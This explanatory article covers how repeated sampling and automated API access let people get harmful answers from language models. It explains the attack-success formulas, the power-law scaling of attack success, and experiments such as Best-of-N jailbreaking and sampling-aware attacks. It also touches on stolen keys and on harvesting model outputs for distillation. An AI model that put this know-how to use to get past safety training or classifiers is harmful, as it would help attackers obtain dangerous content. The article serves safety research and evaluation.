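# Misuse of language model interfaces through repeated sampling and automated access

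## What does a model's interface offer, and why do its answers vary?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models and run them on their own servers. Customers can type to a model in a chat window or use an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests without a person typing them. The companies also train their models to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud.

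Misuse of language model interfaces often exploits two of their ordinary features, random sampling and automated access. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it on a later attempt. An API lets a program make thousands of attempts, or give the model thousands of separate tasks, in the time a person would need for a few. People who misuse models at this scale also need accounts, which some of them steal. Some want the model's answers to help build their own model.

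### From scores to words

A model builds its answer one token at a time. A token is a fragment of text: a short word, part of a longer one, a punctuation mark. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The random draw is what the field calls sampling. The conversion follows this formula:

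$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here z_i is the score of token i and p_i is its probability. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more varied when raised.

Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "The sky today is", and only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2 for "blue", 1 for "clear" and 0 for "grey".

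| Temperature | "blue" | "clear" | "grey" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

(Two of the rows add up to 101% because of rounding.) The scores are the same in every row, but halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles the differences between them before the exponential function is applied, so the most likely word becomes even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the model still writes "grey" about once in 63 tries. The words that follow have to continue from "grey", so one unlikely draw early in an answer can change the rest of it.

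Some services let customers exclude the least likely tokens. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's main API functions, describes a setting that limits the draw to just enough of the most probable tokens to reach a chosen share of the total probability. With a share of 90%, the example at temperature 1 keeps "blue" and "clear", which together have 91% of the probability, and drops "grey".

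As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1. Scores can't be divided by a temperature of exactly 0, so at that setting software simply picks the top-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Because this involves no random draw, the same request should in theory always produce the same answer.

### Why temperature 0 does not settle the answer

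A hosted model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), gives the best-known explanation. They asked a large open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the physicist's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

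The cause is that computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they are added can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is too small to register in the stored sum. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. He and Thinking Machines Lab reject the common explanation that the order varies because graphics chips run many calculations in parallel and add up the parts in whatever order they finish. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives results that match to the last bit, and running a language model typically involves no step where the finishing order matters.

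Another proposed explanation for why answers vary is the load from other customers. A server processes requests that arrive at about the same time in a batch. Its size affects how the software splits up long sums, and therefore the last digits of every score in the batch. When two tokens are almost tied, a change in those digits is enough to swap their order. An identical set of requests would produce identical answers, but no single customer can see or control how busy the server is.

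When the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were the same, but the new calculations were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with standard software took 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, built on that work within weeks. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced differences between runs to another cause, the numerical precision of the calculation, and proposed storing a model's parameters in 16 bits while computing in 32.

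How much answers vary at temperature 0 depends on the model. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, compared answers from small models across five runs at this setting. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical answers on 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B on only 17.6%. Commercial providers don't promise identical answers. OpenAI used to offer a "seed", a number meant to make the random draws repeatable, but warned that "Determinism is not guaranteed" and has since marked the setting as deprecated.

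### Refusals as probabilities

A model produces a refusal by the same process as any other text. Safety training adjusts the model's parameters so that, after a harmful request, the tokens of a refusal become very likely and those of a harmful answer very unlikely. The formula above turns any finite score into a probability greater than zero, so this kind of training can't be relied on to do more than make harmful answers very unlikely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), an experiment on how researchers measure attacks, suggests that conventional training may amount to "probabilistic suppression rather than robust behavioral exclusion".

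Larsen measured how often a model's answers to the same harmful request vary. He gave 876 requests from two public test collections, unaltered, to four small open-weight models. He ran each request 20 times per model, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once in the 20 runs.

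Most requests got the same label every time, and many of the changes that did occur were between a flat refusal and a hedged, partly helpful answer. When Larsen counted partial help as a refusal, the average share of unstable requests fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests to reproduce copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while the models' answers to requests about self-harm hardly varied.

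Answers became less consistent at higher temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label changed across five runs rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Yet full compliance with harmful requests was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0% of answers. Larsen suspects that the models were simply less coherent at that temperature.

The models in that study have 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages don't carry over, but the general point does. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies the model) describes its handling of single harmful requests as a frequency, reporting high "harmless response rates". Anthropic's September 2026 card for the more capable Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model gave undesirable responses to such requests "somewhat more often than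 recent Claude models".

A safety test that sends a request once samples one answer from a distribution of possible answers. One sample is often enough. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single run matched the majority verdict of five runs for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. But a majority verdict doesn't measure the risk from someone who needs only one harmful answer, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that such answers can be so rare that they appear only after thousands of samples. That risk depends on the per-attempt probability, *p*, which is the chance that one attempt at a given request yields a harmful answer.

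Researchers have a small vocabulary for measuring this. A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. A judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, set the pieces out as a chain: an attacker turns a harmful request into an input, the model responds, and the judge returns a score *s* of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The attack success rate for a collection of K requests, with one attempt at each, is the expected share of ones:

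$$\mathrm{ASR}@1 = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i\right]$$

The attack success rate at *k* allows *k* attempts per request and counts a request as soon as any one of them succeeds.

The same single-attempt success rate can describe very different situations. For ten harmful requests, a 10% rate could mean that the model always answers one and never answers the others, or that it answers each of them on one attempt in ten. Further attempts change nothing in the first case, but in the second they eventually get an answer to every request.

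Some refusals come from classifiers, separate models that providers increasingly use to screen requests or answers and block those they flag as harmful. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that software receives such a block as a response with a machine-readable label naming the policy area. Anthropic also calls this a refusal, although the model may not have written any of it.

### What changes when software does the asking

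Someone using a chat window logs in, types a message and waits for a reply. The provider's application chooses the temperature and usually adds instructions that the user never sees. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in its chat application, the safety instructions there improved the model's behaviour. Over an API, the customer's program supplies the instructions or leaves them out.

The program must send Anthropic an API key, a secret string that identifies the account, with every request. Anthropic bills the account by the token. Opus 5.5 costs 4 dollars per million tokens of input and 20 dollars per million of output. Whoever holds the key can spend the owner's money, which makes keys worth stealing. Anthropic's *Release notes* record two precautions. Since July 2026 customers have been able to give new keys an expiry date, and since November to restrict the network addresses from which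 a key works.

A program can also send many requests in parallel, up to a rate limit, which caps how many requests or tokens an account may use in a given time. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, its caps are meant "to mitigate misuse and manage capacity". In November 2026 the standard caps ran from 1,000 to 13,000 requests a minute, depending on the model and the customer's tier. Monthly spending caps ran from 500 to 200,000 dollars. New customers may start with lower caps. The caps apply to a whole organisation, so extra keys on the same account don't raise them. For work that can wait, customers can submit up to 100,000 requests as one batch, at half the normal price according to Anthropic's *Batch processing*.

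None of this is suspicious in itself. A company that sorts customer emails or translates a product catalogue needs this volume of requests, so a provider that looked only at volume would have trouble telling it from an abuser.

APIs have traditionally also exposed more of a model's settings and outputs. OpenAI's reference lists options to set a temperature between 0 and 2, request several answers at once, and see the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position, though it notes that newer models may not support every setting. Developers have begun to remove some of these controls. According to Anthropic's notes, Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a customer changes the temperature. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has fixed the temperature of its Kimi K2.6. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer posted an error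 message saying that the model accepted only the default value of 1.

Answers are still random when the temperature is fixed. If it is fixed at 1, the customer cannot use greedy decoding, and the model still samples every answer.

### Three kinds of misuse

The simplest way to abuse an API is to repeat a refused request until the model answers it. This works only if the model's answers vary and *p*, the chance of a harmful answer on a single attempt, is above zero. The chance of getting at least one harmful answer then grows with the number of attempts.

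Automating harmful work depends on volume rather than on variation in the model's answers. A fraudster who wants ten thousand personalised messages may never be refused, because each message looks like ordinary correspondence on its own. A perfectly consistent model would be no safer here than a variable one, because the harm comes from how someone uses the full set of messages, which the model never processes together.

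Harvesting is collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model on them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, which is a normal commercial practice with permission but disputed or illicit without it. OpenAI's API, for example, has an option to store answers for the company's own distillation service. Anthropic's terms restrict duplicating its models' outputs, and since June 2026 its API has had a separate refusal label for requests it blocks on those grounds. A harvester's questions can be entirely harmless, such as questions about mathematics or programming, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop harvesting.

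## How fast does the risk of a harmful answer grow with repeated attempts?

For a single request, the answer follows from the per-attempt probability *p*. One attempt fails to produce a harmful answer with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all *k* of them fail is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *k* times. Whatever is left over is the chance of at least one harmful answer:

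$$P(\text{at least one harmful answer in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 10% after 10 attempts, 60% after 90 and 95% after 299. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* uses the figure for 90 attempts to show that an attack can look far more effective just because a test allowed more attempts.

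While *p* is small, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer depends almost entirely on *k* times *p*. When *k* equals 1/*p*, that chance is about 63%, as with 100 attempts at 1% or a million attempts at one in a million. An even chance takes roughly 0.69/*p* attempts. For *p* = 0.1%, that is 693 attempts, which a program sending 1,000 requests a minute can make in under a minute. For one in a million, it is about 693,000 attempts, or just under 12 hours at the same rate. Safety training that makes *p* ten times smaller therefore forces an attacker to make ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which is a real obstacle for someone typing prompts by hand but only a modest one for software.

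### Why the average grows more slowly

Researchers usually test a collection of requests and report the attack success rate at *k*, the average chance that a request succeeds at least once in *k* attempts. For each request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with *k*. If each attempt has a *p* = 1% chance of success, every further 100 attempts cut the chance of total failure to about 37% of what it was. The average of this chance across the collection need not fall exponentially, because *p* can differ between requests.

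It usually doesn't. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed data from earlier experiments, including "Best-of-N" attacks that tried 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times each. For most of the models, the average followed a power law:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}@k) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

Here log is the natural logarithm, and *a* and *b* are positive constants fitted to the data. When the success rate is high, the left side nearly equals the share of requests still without a harmful answer (at a success rate of 95%, the left side is 0.051 and the share is 0.05). Because this is a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts divides the left side by 10 to the power *b*. If *b* is 0.3, that number is about 2, so going from 100 attempts to 1,000 roughly halves the left side, and so does going from 1,000 to 10,000.

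The fitted exponents for six commercial models of 2024 ranged from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. Halving the left side would take about 15 times as many attempts for Gemini 1.5 Pro and about four times as many for GPT-4o mini. The same pattern appears when small models make repeated attempts at mathematics problems. The monkeys in the title come from an earlier paper on that work, *Large Language Monkeys*.

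Schaeffer and colleagues then plotted each request separately and, for every model, found the exponential decline that the formula predicts. The puzzle is why the average of these exponential curves falls so much more slowly.

### An example with ten requests

Suppose a collection has ten harmful requests. Five are easy, with *p* = 0.1, and five are hard, with *p* = 0.001. The formula gives these chances of at least one harmful answer:

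| Attempts per request | Each easy request | Each hard request | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 100% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Almost all of the rise over the first ten attempts comes from the easy requests. By 100 attempts, each of these has almost certainly produced a harmful answer already, so they no longer add to the rise. All of the climb from 55% to 82% comes from the hard requests, which added very little at the start.

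If all ten requests had *p* = 5.05%, the collection would have the same single-attempt success rate, but after 100 attempts the average would be 99% instead of 55%. A collection with a lower success rate at one attempt can even have a higher rate after many. If all ten requests had *p* = 2%, the success rate would be 2% at one attempt and 87% at 100. Feng and colleagues observed such a reversal when they compared attack methods on a commercial model. The method with the lower success rate at one attempt had the higher rate by the fifteenth.

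A success rate after many attempts is also hard to interpret. A rate of 50% after 100 attempts could come from ten requests that each have a *p* = 0.69% chance of success per attempt, or from five requests that the model always answers and five that it never answers. For this reason, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns against using its own success rate after 100 attempts as an estimate of *p*.

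A person's chance of success differs from the average and depends on which answers they would accept. For someone who needs an answer to one particular hard request, the table's hard column gives the chances. Someone who would accept a harmful answer to any of the ten requests has a 41% chance of getting one after trying each request once.

### How hard requests produce a power law

Two levels of difficulty give a curve with two stages, and the same reasoning applies to real collections, which have many levels. After *k* attempts, nearly all requests with *p* well above 1/*k* have produced a harmful answer, and most of those with *p* well below 1/*k* have not. The share still without a harmful answer is therefore roughly the share with *p* below 1/*k*. Making ten times as many attempts divides that boundary by ten. If each tenfold increase leaves the same fraction of the remaining requests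 below the boundary, the average share without a harmful answer follows a power law in *k*.

To make this exact, let *f*(*p*) be the density of per-attempt probabilities, which describes how thickly the requests are packed around each value of *p*. The average chance that all *k* attempts fail is then an integral over the whole collection. For large *k*, only values of *p* close to zero still matter, and there (1 − *p*)^*k* is almost equal to *e*^(−*kp*). If the density near zero behaves like *C* times *p*^(*b*−1), for some constant *C*, the integral becomes:

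$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp \;\approx\; C\int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(*b*) is a constant for any given *b*. When the success rate is close to 100%, its negative logarithm nearly equals this failure rate and so follows the observed power law, with *a* = *C*Γ(*b*). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the reverse. Under mild conditions, if the average follows a power law with exponent *b*, then the density near zero must behave like *p*^(*b*−1).

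When *b* = 1, the density of *p* is flat near zero. For example, if *p* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after *k* attempts is exactly 1/(*k* + 1), or 1% after 99 attempts. When *b* is below 1, the density rises increasingly steeply as *p* approaches zero, so hard requests are more common and the average failure rate falls more slowly. All six exponents fitted to the attack data were below one half.

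Feng and colleagues derive the same law from a more restrictive assumption, that the values of *p* follow a Beta distribution. Beta distributions are a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that statisticians often use for unknown probabilities. Under this assumption, the share of unanswered requests falls as *k* to the power −α, where α is the parameter that governs the curve near zero. The theorem holds more generally, for any density with the right shape near zero, whatever its shape elsewhere.

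This also explains the one exception, Llama 3 8B, whose success rate rose faster than any power law allows. The attack succeeded on all 159 requests within 10,000 attempts, so this model had no group of requests with *p* close enough to zero to slow the rise in the average. The ten-request example behaves the same way after enough attempts. Its failure rate drops from 18% at 1,000 attempts to about 0.002% at 10,000, because no request has a *p* below 0.001.

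But every real test collection is finite, so it has a hardest request. If that request's *p* is above zero, the average must eventually fall exponentially, at a rate set by that request. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) goes further and disputes the power law itself. It finds that the exponent drifts upward with the number of attempts until the hardest request dominates the average. The theorem still holds, because it describes what happens if the density has a certain shape all the way down to zero. Testing with 10,000 attempts can't establish whether any real collection has that shape, because it shows how many requests have a *p* too small to measure but not how those small values are distributed. The power law is best read as a good description over the range that researchers have tested.

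Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why the hard requests are spread out in this way. People who build test collections may deliberately include a range of difficulties, and researchers may be more likely to write about a neat pattern than a messy one. If the first is right, the exponent partly reflects how someone put the collection together. Feng and colleagues also caution that their fitted values apply to a particular collection and attack procedure and may change with either. An exponent of 0.3, unlike a parameter count, is therefore not a fixed property of a model.

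### When attempts are not independent

The formula for *k* attempts holds only if the attempts are independent samples. The clearest exception is a model run at temperature 0 on fully deterministic software, which gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, so repeating the prompt adds no risk.

Partial dependence is harder to spot. Suppose a provider runs two versions of a model, one with *p* = 2% for a given request and one with *p* = 0, and each account stays on the version it is assigned. The average per-attempt probability is 1%, but the chance of a harmful answer after 90 attempts is 42% instead of 60%, and it can never exceed 50%. As with the ten requests, putting the average *p* into the formula overstates the growth whenever *p* varies between cases and stays fixed within each. Attempts are also not independent if the provider reacts to earlier ones, for instance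 by suspending the account.

The attempts behind the power law weren't fully independent either. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the harmful-request data came from a procedure that worked in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success. They call this a second-order correction that doesn't change the theorems, which is fair because the theorems are pure mathematics, but it does affect the numerical estimates. They estimated each exponent in two ways, from the average curve and from the spread of individual probabilities. The two estimates agreed less well for the harmful requests than for the mathematics problems, where every attempt was a separate draw. They suspect the stopping rule is the reason.

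### When p may be zero

Some requests may never yield a harmful answer, however often someone repeats them. Sampling from the full vocabulary keeps *p* above zero, but a classifier or sampling only from the most probable tokens can reduce it to zero. If one of the ten requests in the example had *p* = 0, the average could never pass 90%, and the left side of the power law would level off at about 0.105 instead of continuing towards zero.

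Repetition alone cannot confirm that *p* is zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a test in which Olmo 3 7B, a small open-weight model, answered 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each. For 82% of the requests, none of the answers were harmful. But 10,000 harmless answers rule out only values of *p* above about 0.03%, at the usual 95% confidence.

To estimate lower probabilities, the researchers altered copies of the models so that harmful answers became more common, sampled from those copies, and corrected for how much more likely each answer had become. Some estimates for the original models were as low as a few in a trillion, and at least one was zero. At one in a trillion, a program sending 1,000 requests a minute would need more than 1,300 years for an even chance of getting a harmful answer, so in practice the risk hardly differs from zero. The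 lowest estimates call for some caution, however, because the researchers checked their method against ordinary sampling, and 10,000 ordinary samples cannot measure anything that rare. An estimate of zero means only that no harmful answer appeared among the samples from the altered copy.

### When the attacker adapts

The formula also requires *p* to stay the same from one attempt to the next. That doesn't mean the wording has to stay the same. If a program picks each wording at random by a fixed rule, *p* is simply the average over all the wordings it might pick, and Feng and colleagues define an attempt in this way, as one run of the entire chain from attacker to judge. The formula breaks down when someone learns from earlier refusals and changes approach. Each attempt *j* then has its own probability, which depends on what came before:

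$$P(\text{at least one harmful answer in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-p_j)$$

Here *p_j* is the chance that attempt *j* succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. If these chances rise as the attacker learns, the risk grows faster than the simple formula predicts from the first attempt's chance of success.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives partial evidence of how much *p* can vary with wording. In its experiment, another model reworded each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, keeping the meaning and without trying to get around the refusals. The estimated probability of a harmful answer still often changed by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold rise in *p*, from one in a million to one in a thousand, would reduce the attempts needed for an even chance of a harmful answer from about 693,000 to 693.

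Ordinary rewording differs from a determined search, and it can lower *p* as well as raise it. But it shows that each wording of a harmful request has its own *p*, even when the aim is the same. A request that failed 10,000 times in one form may have a very different *p* in another, so the curve measured for the first form does not bound the risk from the second.

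## What have experiments with repeated attempts found?

The simplest experiment is to send a model the same harmful request many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by researchers at New York University and Columbia University, describes one such experiment, which included the test of Olmo 3 7B in the previous section. The researchers sent the same 313 requests to Olmo and four other small open-weight models, all with safety training, and collected 10,000 answers to each request from each model. A judge model scored every answer on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. They also collected one greedy answer to each request, which is closer to how researchers usually run a safety test.

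| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On the single-answer test, Olmo 3 7B gave a harmful answer to one request out of 313. Over 10,000 attempts, it gave at least one harmful answer to 56 of the requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number of requests that got a harmful answer rose from five to about 230.

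The columns differ in decoding method as well as number of attempts, with greedy decoding in the first and sampling at temperature 1 in the second. The decoding method probably explains little of the gap, since Larsen found that full compliance with harmful requests was least common at temperature 1. Errors by the judge are a bigger concern, because a request counts as a success if the judge wrongly flags even one of 10,000 answers.

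The number of attempts also changed which model looked safer. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B tied on the greedy test. In the repeated test, Llama at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but the order reversed after about 1,000 attempts per request, and by 10,000 Llama was ten percentage points worse. Llama must have had more requests with a small but nonzero *p*, which a short test can't find. Someone who chose between the models based on a few answers per request would have picked Llama, which holds up less well against an attacker who makes thousands of attempts.

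Smaller experiments with unaltered requests had similar results. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, also tested Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave a harmful answer to 46% of requests within 50 attempts and to 65% within 1,000. They used different requests and a lower threshold for harm, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the 74% above. Twenty times as many attempts added only 19 percentage points, and such slow growth is expected when the remaining requests are the hard ones.

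*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested 50 requests on Llama 2 7B, an older model. None succeeded in the baseline test. With 100 answers to each unaltered request, half succeeded according to a judge model, and all 50 succeeded according to a cruder check for refusal phrases only.

Rare harmful answers matter even if nobody is attacking the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* gives the example of a model that receives a million requests a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. That model produces at least one harmful answer a day on average, even if no user repeats a request. The paper's experiment covered only single requests to small models that answer without reasoning first, so its percentages don't apply to today's leading models.

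### From changing the settings to changing the request

Research on this kind of weakness began with the settings that control sampling. In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Huang and colleagues (2023) showed that varying these settings could make open-weight models give harmful answers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can change its settings freely, while customers of a hosted model can change only what the provider allows.

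Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, varied the request between attempts. Their program randomly changed the form of a harmful request while keeping its meaning recognisable, sent it to the model and had a judge model check the answer. It repeated this with new random changes until it got a harmful answer or reached a fixed limit. The method works through an ordinary API because it doesn't need access to the model's parameters or token probabilities.

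The 159 harmful requests are the ones from the power-law analysis in the previous section. People reviewed every answer the judge flagged, to remove false alarms. An answer counted as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded at least once, with up to 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio.

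| Model | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | no audio input |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

The audio figure for GPT-4o is for the version that handles live speech, and the Gemini tests ran without Google's optional safety filter. Text requests sent once, without alteration, succeeded in 0.6% of cases (1 of 159) on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

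Most of these successes took far fewer than 10,000 attempts. After 100 attempts, the success rate was 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, where the run cost about 9 dollars. On the Claude and GPT models, between 53% and 71% of all successes came within the first 100 attempts, compared with 22% to 30% on the Gemini models.

Resistance also varied with the type of input. With 7,200 attempts per request, text attempts succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-4o and image attempts on 56%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate was ten percentage points higher with audio than with text. A model's resistance to text requests therefore does not reliably predict its resistance to the same requests in images or audio.

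### What the random changes added

Each attempt in this experiment had two sources of randomness, the changes to the request and the model's own sampling. To separate them, Hughes and colleagues also repeated the unaltered requests 500 times. On three leading commercial models of the time, the altered requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as the unaltered ones. Plain repetition therefore had a success rate of roughly 3% to 19% after 500 attempts.

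When they ran the attack again at temperature 0, the success rate for text fell by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop. Because every attempt used a new prompt, fixing the temperature at 0 would have given a provider much less protection than it would against repeats of the same prompt.

The higher success rate may have come from eventually finding a wording that reliably breaks the model, or simply from making more attempts, each with a low chance of success. To find out, the researchers took prompts that had worked once and sent each of them another 100 times. At temperature 1, text prompts worked again about 30% of the time on average, image prompts 25% and audio prompts 15%.

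On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text prompts that had worked once worked again 46% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a single unaltered request. These prompts were not reliable, since they failed on most repeats, but they worked far more often than the original request. The random changes therefore seem to have produced some wordings with a much higher *p* than the original, and the successful prompts came disproportionately from those.

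Hughes and colleagues found no pattern in which wordings worked. The successful changes had no clear relation to the content of the request, and models given lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts couldn't identify what distinguished them. This kind of weakness is therefore hard to patch one prompt at a time.

The same requests tended to be hard for models from different companies. When the researchers ranked the requests by how many attempts each took, the rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. This suggests that part of the variation in *p* comes from the requests and not from the quirks of one model.

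Before publishing, the researchers told other leading developers about the weakness through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In the final version, presented at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) added OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to the list of systems the attack could get past. The commercial models in these tests have all been superseded, so the percentages show how models resisted this attack in 2024, not how current ones would.

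### How much of an attack's success comes from sampling?

Many published attacks revise a prompt step by step, using a score or another model's feedback to improve the next version. Researchers call this optimisation and usually credit it with any success the attack has. But an attack that makes many revisions may also collect many answers, and some of those would have been harmful even if the prompt had not improved.

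Beyer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of revising prompts from the effect of sampling more answers. They ran five published attack methods on 100 harmful requests against four open-weight models, saved every intermediate prompt, and sampled many answers to each one. The study used more than five billion tokens. Shifting computing effort from revising prompts to sampling answers, without increasing the total, raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points.

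The table shows how the effects interact in their results for the most effective of the five methods. It gives the share of requests that succeeded with an early prompt and with the final prompt, for one answer and for 50 answers.

| Model | Early prompt, 1 answer | Early prompt, 50 answers | Final prompt, 1 answer | Final prompt, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11% | 44% | 20% | 87% |
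| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 46% | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with an added defence | 1% | 7% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B with extra safety training | 0% | 4% | 4% | 52% |

Collecting 50 answers to an early prompt worked better than collecting one answer to the final prompt for Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The early prompts may not have helped at all on Llama 3.1 8B, since their 46% rate is the same as the one Beyer and colleagues measured for 50 answers to unaltered requests.

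Optimisation did raise the success rate. On Llama 3.1 8B, the final optimised prompts reached 79% with 50 answers, while unaltered requests reached 65% with 1,000. On the Llama 2 model, more answers or more optimisation alone brought the rate to 4%, but combining them brought it to 52%.

This is why the study has no single figure for how much of the success comes from sampling. On Llama 3.1 8B, the extra answers alone add 24 percentage points to the starting success rate of 22%, and the extra optimisation alone adds 15. Together they add 57, which is 18 more than the sum of their separate gains. In the earlier formulas, optimisation raises *p* and sampling raises *k*. Raising *p* from one in a thousand to one in fifty adds only about 2 percentage points to the chance that a single answer succeeds, but over 50 answers it lifts the chance of at least one success from about 5% to 64%.

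When Beyer and colleagues compared later prompts with the first one, only the method in the table improved them consistently, and a second method did so to a lesser extent. For the other three, much of the apparent progress over the course of an attack may have come from the growing number of answers. One of those three starts with a ready-made template that already worked very well on two of the models, so it had little room to improve.

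Where optimisation did help, it mainly reduced refusals. When the model did not refuse, its answers were about as likely to be seriously harmful late in the process as at the start. Many were compliant in tone but incomplete or irrelevant.

The safety ranking depended on the number of answers, as in the experiment with unaltered requests. Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B after one answer and less safe after 50. Beyer and colleagues conclude that tests based on a single greedy answer overestimate how well models resist attack. All the models they tested had fewer than ten billion parameters, and they leave open whether the result holds for larger ones.

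### Figures for current models

Much of the evidence on newer models comes from their developers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which automated attackers talk to the model over several turns, read its replies and adjust their approach. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one. The pass rate is therefore one minus the attack success rate at *k*, where *k* = *n*.

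OpenAI reports that Astra did better on this test than its earlier models, but it shows the results only in a chart, and the text gives no success rate for any number of attempts. The test covers the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect it in normal use, so the success rate against the complete service should be lower.

*Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before the system card, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts the tests allowed.

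Without that detail, the figure is little help in estimating the risk from repetition. Even if it comes from one answer per request, 20 independent attempts at each could succeed on anywhere from 8.5% of requests, if the same ones succeed every time, to 83%, if every request has the same chance of success.

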